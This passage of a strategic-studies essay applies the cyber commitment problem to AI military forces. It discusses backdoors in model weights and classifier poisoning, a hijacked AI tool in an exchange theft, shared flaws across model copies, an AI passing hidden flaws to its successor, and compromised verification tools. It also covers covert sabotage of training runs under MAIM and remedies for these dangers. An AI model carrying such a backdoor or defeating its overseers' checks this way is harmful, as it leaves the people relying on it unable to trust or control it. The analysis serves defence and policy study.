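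The balance probably depends on the target. Organisations connected to the internet offer many ways back in, which has helped Volt Typhoon. A closed military network offers few, so an implant lost there would be harder to replace. But outside experts cannot search secret military software for flaws, so its owner has to run the AI tools itself and test every fix before relying on it. Fixing a flaw also does not remove an intruder who is already inside and no longer needs it.

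AI bug-finding is even less help against a backdoor in a model's weights, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted in an older forecast that early intrusion would become more attractive, because an attacker who wants to deceive an AI system that guards a network may need to study it or tamper with it during development, well before any conflict. The concern about tampering has some experimental support. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens what another model reads or writes.

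An attacker may not need to poison a model if it can take over one that the victim already trusts. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. In November, a Futurism report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, in which the attackers held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and that hijacking it was the only new element in the attack. An armed force that gives AI tools wide access to its networks would create a similar opening, even if it had checked the models for backdoors.

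## Applying the argument to conflict between AI systems

Gartzke and Lindsay wrote about missiles and launch orders. Very little has been published on whether their argument also holds when each side's forces are AI systems, so the case for extending it rests mainly on analogy.

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear strategy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several examples, including a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That threat works only if the victim notices the attack and can still respond, and a hidden implant may prevent both. The review also covers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states should deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Much of the relevant argument comes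 from the debate about MAIM.

Suppose state B uses 1,000 running copies of an AI model to defend its networks, direct its drones and, if necessary, strike back at state A. Its leaders count on those copies much as the state in the opening example counts on its fifty missiles. But A has secretly compromised some or all of the copies by tampering with them directly, with the chips they run on or with a supplier.

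The cyber commitment problem arises in its pure form only if B can show its retaliatory strength, A's access stops working once A reveals it, and B can repair what it finds. Nuclear forces roughly meet these conditions, but AI forces meet them only in some cases.

### Can an AI force show its strength?

A rival can count part of an AI force from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres used for the most advanced models are so large and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily hide them underground. But the number of chips is a poor guide to what the software on them can do. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), recalls that China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors.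 David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that even developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that further training and added tools can make a finished model more capable.

B could demonstrate what its copies can do, but this costs more than parading a missile. Breaking into one of A's networks would use up the flaw that let B in. A good score on a public test gives less away, but doesn't tell A whether the copies would get through its defences in a war. Letting A study the model would be worse. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, explains that the more an attacker knows about a model's design and training data, the easier it is to construct an input that defeats it. In one case, researchers used public information about an antivirus product to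 find strings of characters that the product associated with harmless files. They added the strings to 384 malicious files, and the product passed 84% of them as harmless. (The maker disputed the researchers' description of the flaw and said it had soon fixed it.)

Gartzke and Lindsay assumed that the two sides would agree on the balance of power if there were no hacking. AI rivals might well disagree even without it. An implant would then usually add to an existing disagreement, but if B underrated its copies, the implant would bring B's estimate closer to the truth.

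Better ways to prove strength would not solve the problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses a game in which an AI knows whether the side it is helping is strong or weak and can prove this to a possible attacker. If its side is strong, the AI gains by proving it, because the attacker then stays away. An attacker that understands this will take silence as a sign of weakness, and the defender can end up worse off on average than without the AI. An undetected implant would also undermine the proof. B could honestly demonstrate 1,000 highly skilled copies without deterring A, because A knows that the copies will not work against it.

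#### Whether there would be a second strike

*Strategic Preemption* questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence from another side. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every kind of mental work. The model gives the loser no credible second strike, because the winner dominates it in every domain. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, striking first pays only if the gain from success is greater than

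(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, the gain must be more than 910. If it has a 90% chance, the gain need only be more than about 12. An implant that secretly raised π from 10% to 90% would therefore make A willing to attack for a much smaller prize, while B still thought that only an enormous one could tempt it.

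Not everyone shares the assumption that the winner would be totally dominant. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think other states could probably protect their nuclear systems well enough to keep the ability to launch a second strike, even against a rival with much better AI. If they are right, A must still fear B's missiles no matter how many of B's AI copies it controls, unless B has put those copies in charge of the missiles.

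### When many copies share one flaw

Suppose each of B's 1,000 copies is compromised with probability 0.9. If the compromises are independent, B can expect about 100 clean copies, and the chance that it has fewer than 50 is less than one in a million. If 50 copies are enough to hurt A badly, B has a secure second strike even though A has compromised most of B's copies.

Now suppose that all 1,000 copies come from one source, which is compromised with probability 0.9. There is a 90% chance that B has no clean copies and a 10% chance that it has 1,000. The average is still 100, but B will never have exactly that number.

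Most real forces would fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens if B divides its 1,000 copies equally among several sources, each compromised independently with probability 0.9.

| Separate sources | Copies from each | Chance that no copy is clean | Chance of at least 50 clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 500 | 81% | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 10 | Less than 0.01% | 98% |
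| 1,000 | 1 | Practically zero | Practically certain |

The number of copies B runs is therefore a poor measure of its power to retaliate. If B ran 10,000 copies from one source instead of 1,000, its chance of having at least 50 clean copies would still be 10%. Using ten sources would raise that chance to 65% with no additional copies.

Separate sources are hard to find. Developers often build specialised models by further training a general one, and Hoffman warns that a backdoor in the general model can pass to the models derived from it. A company that supplied such models to both commercial and military customers would be a tempting target. Even models developed separately may fail together, because an input that fools one often fools others trained for the same task. They may also depend on the same chip manufacturer, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

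A shared source also makes the attacker more confident. If A compromises the model that all 1,000 copies come from, it can be fairly sure of every copy, whereas compromising 900 copies one by one would leave it worrying about the other 100. Schneider expects this kind of certainty to encourage a deliberate first strike.

MIRI's essay gives a reason to expect an attack to reach fewer machines. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware has different operators and may be of different types, so the owners would probably notice an attack and stop it, perhaps by switching off the power, before it reached most of the machines. This reasoning applies better to an attack that has to spread than to a dormant flaw that was in every copy from the start.

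Identical copies do help the defender in one way, because a thorough check of one copy covers the rest. A shared flaw can also harm the attacker. Hoffman notes that someone else might discover the backdoor and use it, or that malware written to exploit it might spread beyond its intended targets. If both states build on the same freely available model, A might also be compromising its own forces.

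### When repair is slow

A developer can't fix a flaw that a model learned in training by correcting a line of code. The developer has to retrain the model, and making it resist one kind of deception can leave it open to another. Hoffman quotes two leading researchers who compared the existing defences to "a game of whack-a-mole", and cites a group that broke 13 defences that had seemed to work against attackers who adapt. Hoffman was writing in 2021, mainly about systems that detect malware and intruders. Researchers have since removed many planted backdoors from language models, but they still cannot confirm that a model of unknown history has none.

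Hoffman does not discuss coercion, but slow repair is clearly relevant to it. A could trigger the flaw in one of B's copies, explain what it had done, and make demands. B's easiest response would be to block the trigger before it reached the other copies. That may not reassure B much, because A could have planted several triggers and shown only one. B could also take all its copies out of service until it had retrained them, but that would disarm B in the meantime, which is what A planted the flaw to do.

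If B needs months to remove a backdoor, the backdoor may keep enough of its value after disclosure that, in the bargaining model, A does better by revealing it than by attacking. B would then know about the backdoor, which would remove the main danger Gartzke and Lindsay identify, a victim unaware of the compromise.

Hoffman expects that a defender who suddenly discovers a critical flaw with no easy remedy may consider striking first. B would be reluctant to do this with AI copies it no longer trusted, so it might turn to weapons that did not depend on them, including nuclear ones.

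A might also lose its access by accident. Hoffman points out that systems defending a network may have to keep learning as threats change, so an attack designed for one version may fail against the next. This adds to the use-or-lose pressure on the attacker. Even a trained-in flaw that is hard to remove on purpose can disappear when B retrains its model for another reason. A cannot easily tell whether this has happened without testing the trigger, which might reveal the flaw to B.

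### When the victim has a clean copy

B is in a much better position if it has stored a version of the model that it knows to be clean. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage during training may achieve little for this reason. Developers track a model's performance closely, so they would probably notice the damage and could return to the last good version. They would lose some progress but would not have to understand exactly what the attacker had done. (A backdoor that leaves performance unchanged would be harder to notice in this way.)

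The original cyber commitment problem then returns in full, because B can restore its copies within hours of learning about the implant. Fast repair can therefore make a hidden compromise more dangerous. AI may strengthen this effect. *Conditional Recall* observes that trusting others not to exploit what they learn is especially hard among AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale. An AI defender that saw proof of an intrusion might fix the vulnerability before the two sides could exchange a second message.

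B can reduce this danger by restoring its copies routinely instead of waiting for an alarm. If it reloads every copy from storage each night, A cannot count on its changes to the running copies lasting until a crisis. A would have to break in again every day or compromise the stored version.

Where the compromise sits therefore affects which of Gartzke and Lindsay's six outcomes is most likely. The entries below are judgements, not findings.

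| What A compromised | Can B repair it during a crisis? | What A can do with its access | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies, with a clean version in storage | Yes, within hours | Use it secretly or lose it | Undetected (war) |
| The original model | Perhaps partly | Reveal one trigger and hide others | Coercion, or use-or-lose |
| Chips | Probably not | Reveal the flaw, unless B can work around it | Coercion, or use-or-lose |
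| A supplier | It can replace a part, but perhaps not the supplier | Reveal one implant and plant another | Coercion, then a spiral |

### How could a compromised system check itself?

B can rely on a stored version only if it can tell that the version is clean. Checking a large model by hand is impossible, so B would use software tools and probably other AI models, which A may have compromised too.

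In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem. He explained how to rig a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions, so that it would add a backdoor to the login program. The compiler would also add the rigging to every new version of itself, so a programmer could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. An AI model that helps train and test its successor could pass on a flaw in a similar way.

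Suppose B puts the chance that its model is compromised at 30%. It has a tool that detects 90% of compromises and never raises a false alarm. If the tool itself is not compromised, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. But suppose half of the attacks that compromise the model also compromise the tool, so that it always reports the model as clean. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 19%, and repeating the test can never lower it below about 18%. If a second tool from an unrelated supplier had the same weakness but was compromised independently, one clean result from each tool would lower the chance to about 11%.

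The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a defence against Thompson's attack, and his method also relies on a second, unrelated tool. The programmer rebuilds the suspect compiler with another compiler and checks that the results match exactly. This check is hard to apply to AI, because two models trained separately will differ in almost every parameter even if neither has a backdoor. B could compare how the models behave, but a backdoor does not change a model's behaviour until someone supplies the trigger.

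This uncertainty could affect B in a crisis even if no implant exists. Hoffman writes that a state that discovers an intruder in its training process may have no quick way to find out whether the intruder learned enough to defeat the finished system. An attacker could also try to undermine the defender's trust in its own systems. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky denied allegations that it had uploaded fake malware samples to a shared database so that competitors' products would block legitimate files. A could similarly cause a few conspicuous errors in B's model and claim to control the whole force. Gartzke and Lindsay call this a bluff. It would be more convincing against AI than against missiles, because B would find it very hard to confirm that the claim was false.

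### Private information in conflicts between AI systems

The AI systems in these examples are weapons, and people still do the bargaining. Researchers in cooperative AI study what might happen if AI systems with different goals bargained or fought on their own behalf. They have not studied planted compromise in any depth, but many of them start from the same theory of war as Gartzke and Lindsay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which draws on Fearon, warns that AI systems skilled at attacking other AI systems could make coercion easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

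Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that great intelligence would not by itself prevent conflicts caused by private information. Clifton distinguishes an agent's military strength from the details of any secret technology behind it. An agent that could prove its strength without exposing those details would often do so. An implant makes this very difficult, because the evidence that A would win is also what B needs to find the flaw.

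Clifton also considers an agent that knows it has a weakness so serious that revealing everything about itself would be ruinous. Here, however, only A knows that B has been compromised, so even complete honesty from B would not correct the mistake.

In theory, AI systems could escape this trap by making disclosure conditional on a binding promise. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove that agents able to do this can reach efficient agreements under certain conditions. They say earlier work on computer agents that can read each other's code had mostly neglected conflicts caused by private information. But if A has planted a backdoor in B, B's promises may be worth little to anyone else, since A might be able to make B break them.

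Clifton gives other reasons for doubt about the early years of AGI. Systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. An AGI that stopped to build a more transparent successor might also fall behind its rivals. Partial improvement can do harm too, because an agent that becomes better at committing itself may also make more threats.

If B is an AI that makes its own decisions, A could compromise it in a way that is not possible with a missile force. Instead of disabling B's weapons, A could plant a tendency to give way in B's judgement. B would then back down in a crisis where it had no need to, and there would be no war. The hidden advantage would still have decided the dispute, but by making B too timid instead of too bold.

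### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the fear that one state will gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to achieve this. MAIM is their name for a regime in which every state understands the threat and holds back because of it. Near the bottom of the ladder of possible attacks is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model's weights, its training data or the plants that make its chips, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

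The lower part of the ladder has the problem that Gartzke and Lindsay describe. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge", but they also recommend covert attacks that leave few signs, and such attacks rely on access that works only while it is hidden.

Suppose B is about to begin a training run that A regards as a bid for dominance. A has an implant in B's data centre and warns B to stop. B has searched its networks and found nothing, so it assumes the warning is a bluff. A cannot prove the threat is real without revealing the implant, which B could then remove. B goes ahead, A ruins the run, and deterrence has failed even though A's threat was real. B can then restore an earlier version and try again, but A has used up its access, so its next attack may have to be more visible and more violent.

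A could try to make its threat credible by using a minor implant as a demonstration and keeping better ones in reserve, but B would then start searching for the others.

The misunderstanding can also run the other way, with A overrating its own strength. Suppose B finds A's implant and quietly disables it. B now holds the hidden advantage and has no reason to tell A, which would only look for another way in. A lets B's project go further than it otherwise would, because it thinks it can stop the project at any time. When A tries, the implant fails, and A may have only missiles left to stop a project that is almost finished.

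Threats higher up the ladder do not depend on secrecy, because B cannot hide a large data centre even after A threatens to fire a missile at it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, fear that MAIM could come to rely on such threats alone, because a well-funded AI project might use so many AI systems to fix bugs that covert sabotage and cyberattacks would stop working. They consider this dangerously unstable, since a state might misjudge what a data centre was being used for and fire missiles at it.

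A state can also threaten penalties that have nothing to do with sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short, less specific statement for the public, and it suggests responses such as economic sanctions. Sanctions would be no less effective if the United States revealed in advance that it was prepared to impose them.

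#### Objections to MAIM

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and thinks MAIM fails several of them. One is that a state must be able to tell when its rival has crossed a line. But AI models take over research work gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

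Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a rival. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. A delay may not deter a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance. Its rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to frighten it, which makes a wider war more likely.

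Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim normally knows who launched it and can be almost certain of being able to retaliate. Attacks on AI projects might fail, and a state that threatens one might not dare to carry it out. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who suspected this could dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff.

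The AI Frontiers essay focuses on how little each side can see. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new design and fail to act in time. Closer spying could help, but it could also let each side steal the other's methods, and a state that discovered it might react strongly. Planted access strengthens this objection because a victim that finds an intruder in its training cluster cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy on the project or sabotage it.

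#### The reply from MAIM's supporters

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics mistake MAIM for retaliation, when it is pre-emption, more like the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than the nuclear standoff between the superpowers. The saboteur does not have to survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim could not identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

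The argument about responsibility is only partly convincing. Covert sabotage may slow a project even if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary failure. By the reasoning of Vićić and colleagues' model, it might even lead the victim to abandon a method that would have worked. But a victim that blames its own engineers does not learn that anyone will stop its next attempt, so it is not deterred.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague threats. Their example is that nobody has said exactly which cyberattack would lead the United States to respond with nuclear weapons, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example is awkward because the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has spent years breaking into American infrastructure, including energy companies. A vague threat may have helped discourage an attack on the grid, but it has not discouraged China from planting the access needed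 for one.

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies are already tasked with breaking into rivals' technology, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect military hackers to prepare attacks on AI data centres without much encouragement. If they are right, states will have hidden access to each other's AI projects under any doctrine. Clear public warnings could still reduce misunderstandings about which projects would provoke an attack, but a state could not learn from them whether its own defences had already failed.

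The two sides disagree most sharply about whether AI projects should be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the deterrent depends on mutual vulnerability. Some strategists at RAND, the research institute, prefer the opposite approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. The possibility of hidden compromise favours the RAND approach, at least for AI that a state relies on to retaliate, because a project left open to sabotage that rivals have threatened is also open to sabotage they have kept secret.

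## Ways to reduce the danger and what they cost

The danger Gartzke and Lindsay describe depends on the attacker trusting its implant and the victim trusting its forces. Some proposed remedies would make the attacker doubt its implant or correct the victim's false confidence in its forces. Others are meant to persuade states not to plant implants. Governments have spent money making command systems harder to disable, but many of the other remedies are still only advice from outside experts.

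### Making the attacker doubt its access

State B can make A's implant less reliable by adding links that carry launch orders to B's missiles. Suppose A has an 80% chance of blocking any one link, the links fail independently, and one working link is enough to deliver the order. A then has about a 51% chance of stopping the order if B has three links, and about 41% if B has four.

That small difference can determine whether a deal is possible. In the earlier bargaining example, a working implant raised A's chance of winning by 0.4 and the combined costs of war were 0.2, so no deal could satisfy both sides. A expects to gain less if it knows the implant may fail. With three links its expected gain is still just over 0.2 and bargaining fails, but with four it is about 0.16, which leaves a narrow range of deals. B therefore doesn't have to make its network secure, as long as A doubts the implant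 enough to prefer a settlement.

The links must be independent. Lindsay warns against software monocultures, in which one flaw exposes every system running the same program. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend keeping some non-digital equipment and using several suppliers. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* extends the idea to weapons, because an attacker facing varied aircraft, submarines and missiles needs a separate exploit for each.

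Hardening the few hubs a state already has is cheaper than building more. Schneider considers it less safe because it depends on the defenders winning, and nobody can easily prove in advance that they will.

The United States has tried this remedy. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) found that its navy and air force were each spending about $500 million on strategic command and control, partly to improve cybersecurity. Congress later ordered a "fail-safe" review of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. But modernisation also creates new openings for attack. *“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kier, Rand and Thies, 2022) cites an estimate that almost nine in ten planned American nuclear modernisation programmes include new digital parts.

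A rival may not welcome the improvements. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace brought together American and Chinese experts, who published their findings in 2021. One Chinese participant approved of isolated networks, safer supply chains and back-ups, but said resilience meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability would look like a threat. The distinction is hard to draw, because a command system that keeps working under attack also helps a state that wants to strike first.

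### Telling the rival about it

If A knows about three of B's links but B has kept a fourth secret, A may attack because it wrongly believes B cannot retaliate. The Soviet Union took this risk by not announcing Dead Hand, a system for launching missiles automatically in extreme circumstances. Lindsay therefore wants states to advertise the resilience of their command systems to potential enemies, but accepts that this is politically difficult.

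The United States already does some of this. It occasionally test-launches an unarmed missile on a signal from an aircraft instead of an underground launch centre, and publicises the test. This shows a rival that the airborne back-up works without revealing how to jam it.

Every such display gives an attacker a hint about where to look. B could reveal only how many back-ups it has, but the less it shows, the more easily A can dismiss the claim. B may also be wrong about its back-ups, because a dormant implant does not affect test results. B could honestly advertise four working links when A has compromised them all. The display would then make B more confident without making A hesitate.

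IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, suggests a more modest message, that the United States could assume enemies will get into its NC3 and still keep a credible, if imperfect, deterrent. Leaders who accept this may be less surprised in a crisis but may not behave very differently. In the bargaining example, B raised its offer only when it put the chance of an implant above two-thirds.

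### Giving leaders more time

The United States and Russia can both launch missiles before incoming warheads land. A president who had just heard about an implant in the warning system might have minutes to decide whether a reported attack was real. Kier and colleagues propose letting leaders order retaliation that takes effect only after the first detonations, so they could cancel it if the warning turned out to be false. The drawback is that an attack might destroy some of the missiles before they launch.

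Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a debate among former officials and other experts about a similar plan, with a delay of perhaps ten hours. Supporters thought it would strengthen deterrence. Critics feared that presidents would give the order too readily and that cancelling it might fail. Implants add to the second worry, because code that can block a launch order could also block its cancellation. The plan would ease use-or-lose pressure, but it wouldn't help a victim that suspects no compromise.

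### Promises not to intrude

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) grew out of talks between American and Russian experts outside government. It proposes that both countries stay out of each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems. The ban would include spying, since a victim may mistake it for preparation for an attack. Either country could start by making the pledge alone. The Initiative believes neither would lose intelligence that mattered much to its decisions.

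The Carnegie experts considered four versions of such a promise for the United States and China.

| Promise | A weakness |
|---|---|
| Stay out of agreed types of system, such as command posts and early-warning satellites | Conventional forces use many of the same systems |
| Stay out of particular systems that the other side names | The list tells a hostile state what matters most |
| Take great care, and withdraw or explain if the other side reports an intrusion | The report tells the intruder which implant the victim has found |
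| Keep one of these promises in peacetime only | The promise lapses when fighting starts |

A state that kept a promise not to plant implants in peacetime would also have few to use in a war, because states have to plant most of them well before a crisis.

India and Pakistan have set a precedent for naming protected sites. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992. But the lists cover places such as reactors and enrichment plants, which are much less secret than a command network.

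The Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea of restraint, but the Americans thought it would weaken deterrence. They expected China to start any conflict and did not want to give up a way of stopping its missiles. Kier and colleagues see a similar problem with a total ban, because a state that was certain a nuclear attack was coming, and could prevent it by hacking, would be unlikely to keep its word.

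All three groups also want senior leaders to approve any such operation, but their rules differ in scope. Carnegie's covers a decision to attack NC3 during a conflict. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would require the same approval as for nuclear use before any operation that could disrupt another country's deterrent. If the rule covers only the attack, less senior officials could still install implants in peacetime, and leaders might be relying on those implants by the time a crisis began. American policy has moved away from stricter approval, with a 2018 presidential directive that reportedly made it easier to approve offensive cyber operations short of the use of force.

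#### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors cannot count implants the way they count missiles, because the implants may not exist. A would have to open its hacking operations to B to prove it had planted nothing, and B would have to open its command system to A if it wanted A's help with the search. The Nuclear Threat Initiative accepts that reliable verification may be impossible.

B can search its own networks, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that A has kept its promise. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A has broken the promise by planting an implant, and that B's defenders would have a 2% chance of finding the implant each month. After three years without finding one, B should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that A has cheated. If B does find an implant, a third country may have planted it.

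A promise that nobody can verify may still have some effect if a country that breaks it risks discovery and retaliation in kind. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Three years later, American counterintelligence officials judged that there was less Chinese hacking than before the agreement. The risk of discovery may be a weaker deterrent for nuclear command systems, because commercial theft has many victims, some of whom notice, while a single undetected intrusion could be enough to compromise a command system.

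Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer see another benefit in states promising to stay out. A victim could then more readily assume that an intruder was a criminal or terrorist group, and might react more calmly. That would help when the assumption was correct, but it would also give a cheating state some cover.

#### Official commitments up to 2026

Some official agreements touch on the problem without banning implants. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013 the American and Russian presidents set up a direct line for cyber incidents, a way to exchange notifications through existing nuclear risk centres, and a working group. Kier and colleagues report that this cooperation stalled after the Crimea crisis in 2014. Consultations resumed in 2021, a few months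 before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement included a promise about hacking.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also banned interference with the satellites and other technical means each side used to check compliance. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House thinks there may be more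 room for agreements on AI in nuclear systems than on most other nuclear or AI questions.

Even a signed agreement may never be carried out. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing missile-warning data, but disputes over taxes, legal liability and missile defence kept it from opening.

### Revealing an advantage on purpose

A could correct B's false confidence by revealing what it has. By Mahnken's criteria, the best capabilities to reveal are those that a rival considers important and would need a lot of time and money to counter, especially if their owner can soon follow them with something new. States have historically guarded code-breaking and electronic warfare most closely because a rival can counter them quickly. Most implants can also be countered quickly, so both Mahnken's criteria and Green and Long's theory favour hiding them.

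States have disclosed weapons that still work after a rival learns of them, since seeing a missile does not give a rival a way to disable it. China hid new weapons for years but paraded an anti-ship ballistic missile in 2015, and Russia's president unveiled several new nuclear delivery systems in 2018.

The Carnegie experts describe how A could also gain from revealing an implant. A could let B discover one intrusion, or tell B about it afterwards. B would fix the flaw but might worry that A had other implants. But B would have no reason to offer more unless it thought another implant very likely. It might instead decide that A had used up its best access, or the discovery might start a spiral of hostility.

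### What changes for AI systems

A state that relies on AI can keep reserve copies of its models offline, where an intruder in the main network cannot reach them. These copies cost little, but they contain any flaws from the original training. Guarding against those flaws requires a separately trained model, which costs far more and may be less capable.

B could publish the digital fingerprint of a reserve copy, which would advertise the copy without exposing it. If B later had to restore the model, it could show that the fingerprint still matched. This would rule out tampering after the fingerprint was published, but not a flaw from training.

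Agreements not to tamper with AI models would be even harder to verify than missile treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI, and researchers cannot yet understand a model's internal workings well enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Audits of a model's behaviour can also miss a backdoor.

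#### Proving strength without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that researchers had used one to show that they knew of a flaw in an image-conversion program without revealing the flaw. The proof took about eight minutes.

A could try to solve the cyber commitment problem by proving that it had found a flaw in B's systems while keeping the details to itself. But A would have to say which program contained the flaw, and B could then search that program, replace it or take it out of service. AI tools would probably shorten the search. The proof also would not show that A could reach the program during a war.

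Such proofs are more useful for showing strengths that a rival cannot remove. Without handing over its model's weights, B could prove that the model had passed an agreed test. Researchers have produced such proofs for language models, though making one takes far longer than running the model.

Hardware could provide evidence of other facts. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so inspectors could later check how the developer trained it. That scheme is still a proposal, but some chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running. In October 2025 researchers showed that anyone with physical access to certain servers could forge such statements using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Hardware evidence is therefore weak when the state offering it owns the machines.

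AI agents might also make disclosure conditional on a binding promise, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model. A could then reveal its implant only if B had first committed to bargain as if it could not repair its forces. B would do better under such a deal than in a war it was likely to lose.

The idea exists only in theory. Each agent would have to know that the program it had inspected was the one running, which brings back the problem of trusting the other side's hardware. The arrangement would also reward A for planting the implant, so a state that offered these terms as a general policy would invite more intrusions.

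### The attacker's decision to hold back

Lindsay wants leaders to weigh how an implant could help them in a war against the risk that it will help cause one. Suppose an implant would halve the damage that A suffers in a nuclear war. If A counts only its own losses, it gains from the implant unless the implant at least doubles the chance of war. If the implant would cut the damage by 80% but has a 50% chance of working, the average cut is 40%, and A gains unless the chance of war rises by at least two-thirds.

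This makes restraint harder to justify than Gartzke and Lindsay's argument may suggest, because they think hacking NC3 only slightly increases a very small risk. If the chance of war in a crisis rose from 1% to 1.1% but the damage war would do to A fell by half, A's expected loss would fall by 45%.

The case for restraint is stronger if A cares about losses in B and other countries, which the implant may do nothing to reduce. It is also stronger if A overrates its implant, as some players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* seem to have done. And if B finds the implant, it may build more missiles or give local commanders authority to launch them.

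A could try to keep the implant but bargain as if it did not exist. This would work best if the leaders handling the crisis did not know about the implant, but the rule that they must approve such operations would guarantee that they did. Requiring a president's approval makes a reckless operation less likely, but it also makes the president more confident in a crisis.

The United States has a standing procedure for a similar choice. When the government finds a flaw in commercial software, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in spying and attacks. Outsiders cannot tell whether any state has deliberately stayed out of a rival's nuclear command system, because such restraint leaves no evidence.

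A can remove the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe by planting nothing, even if B cannot verify this, because B is then right to trust its missiles. But B may still suspect A and could blame it for a malfunction or another country's intrusion.
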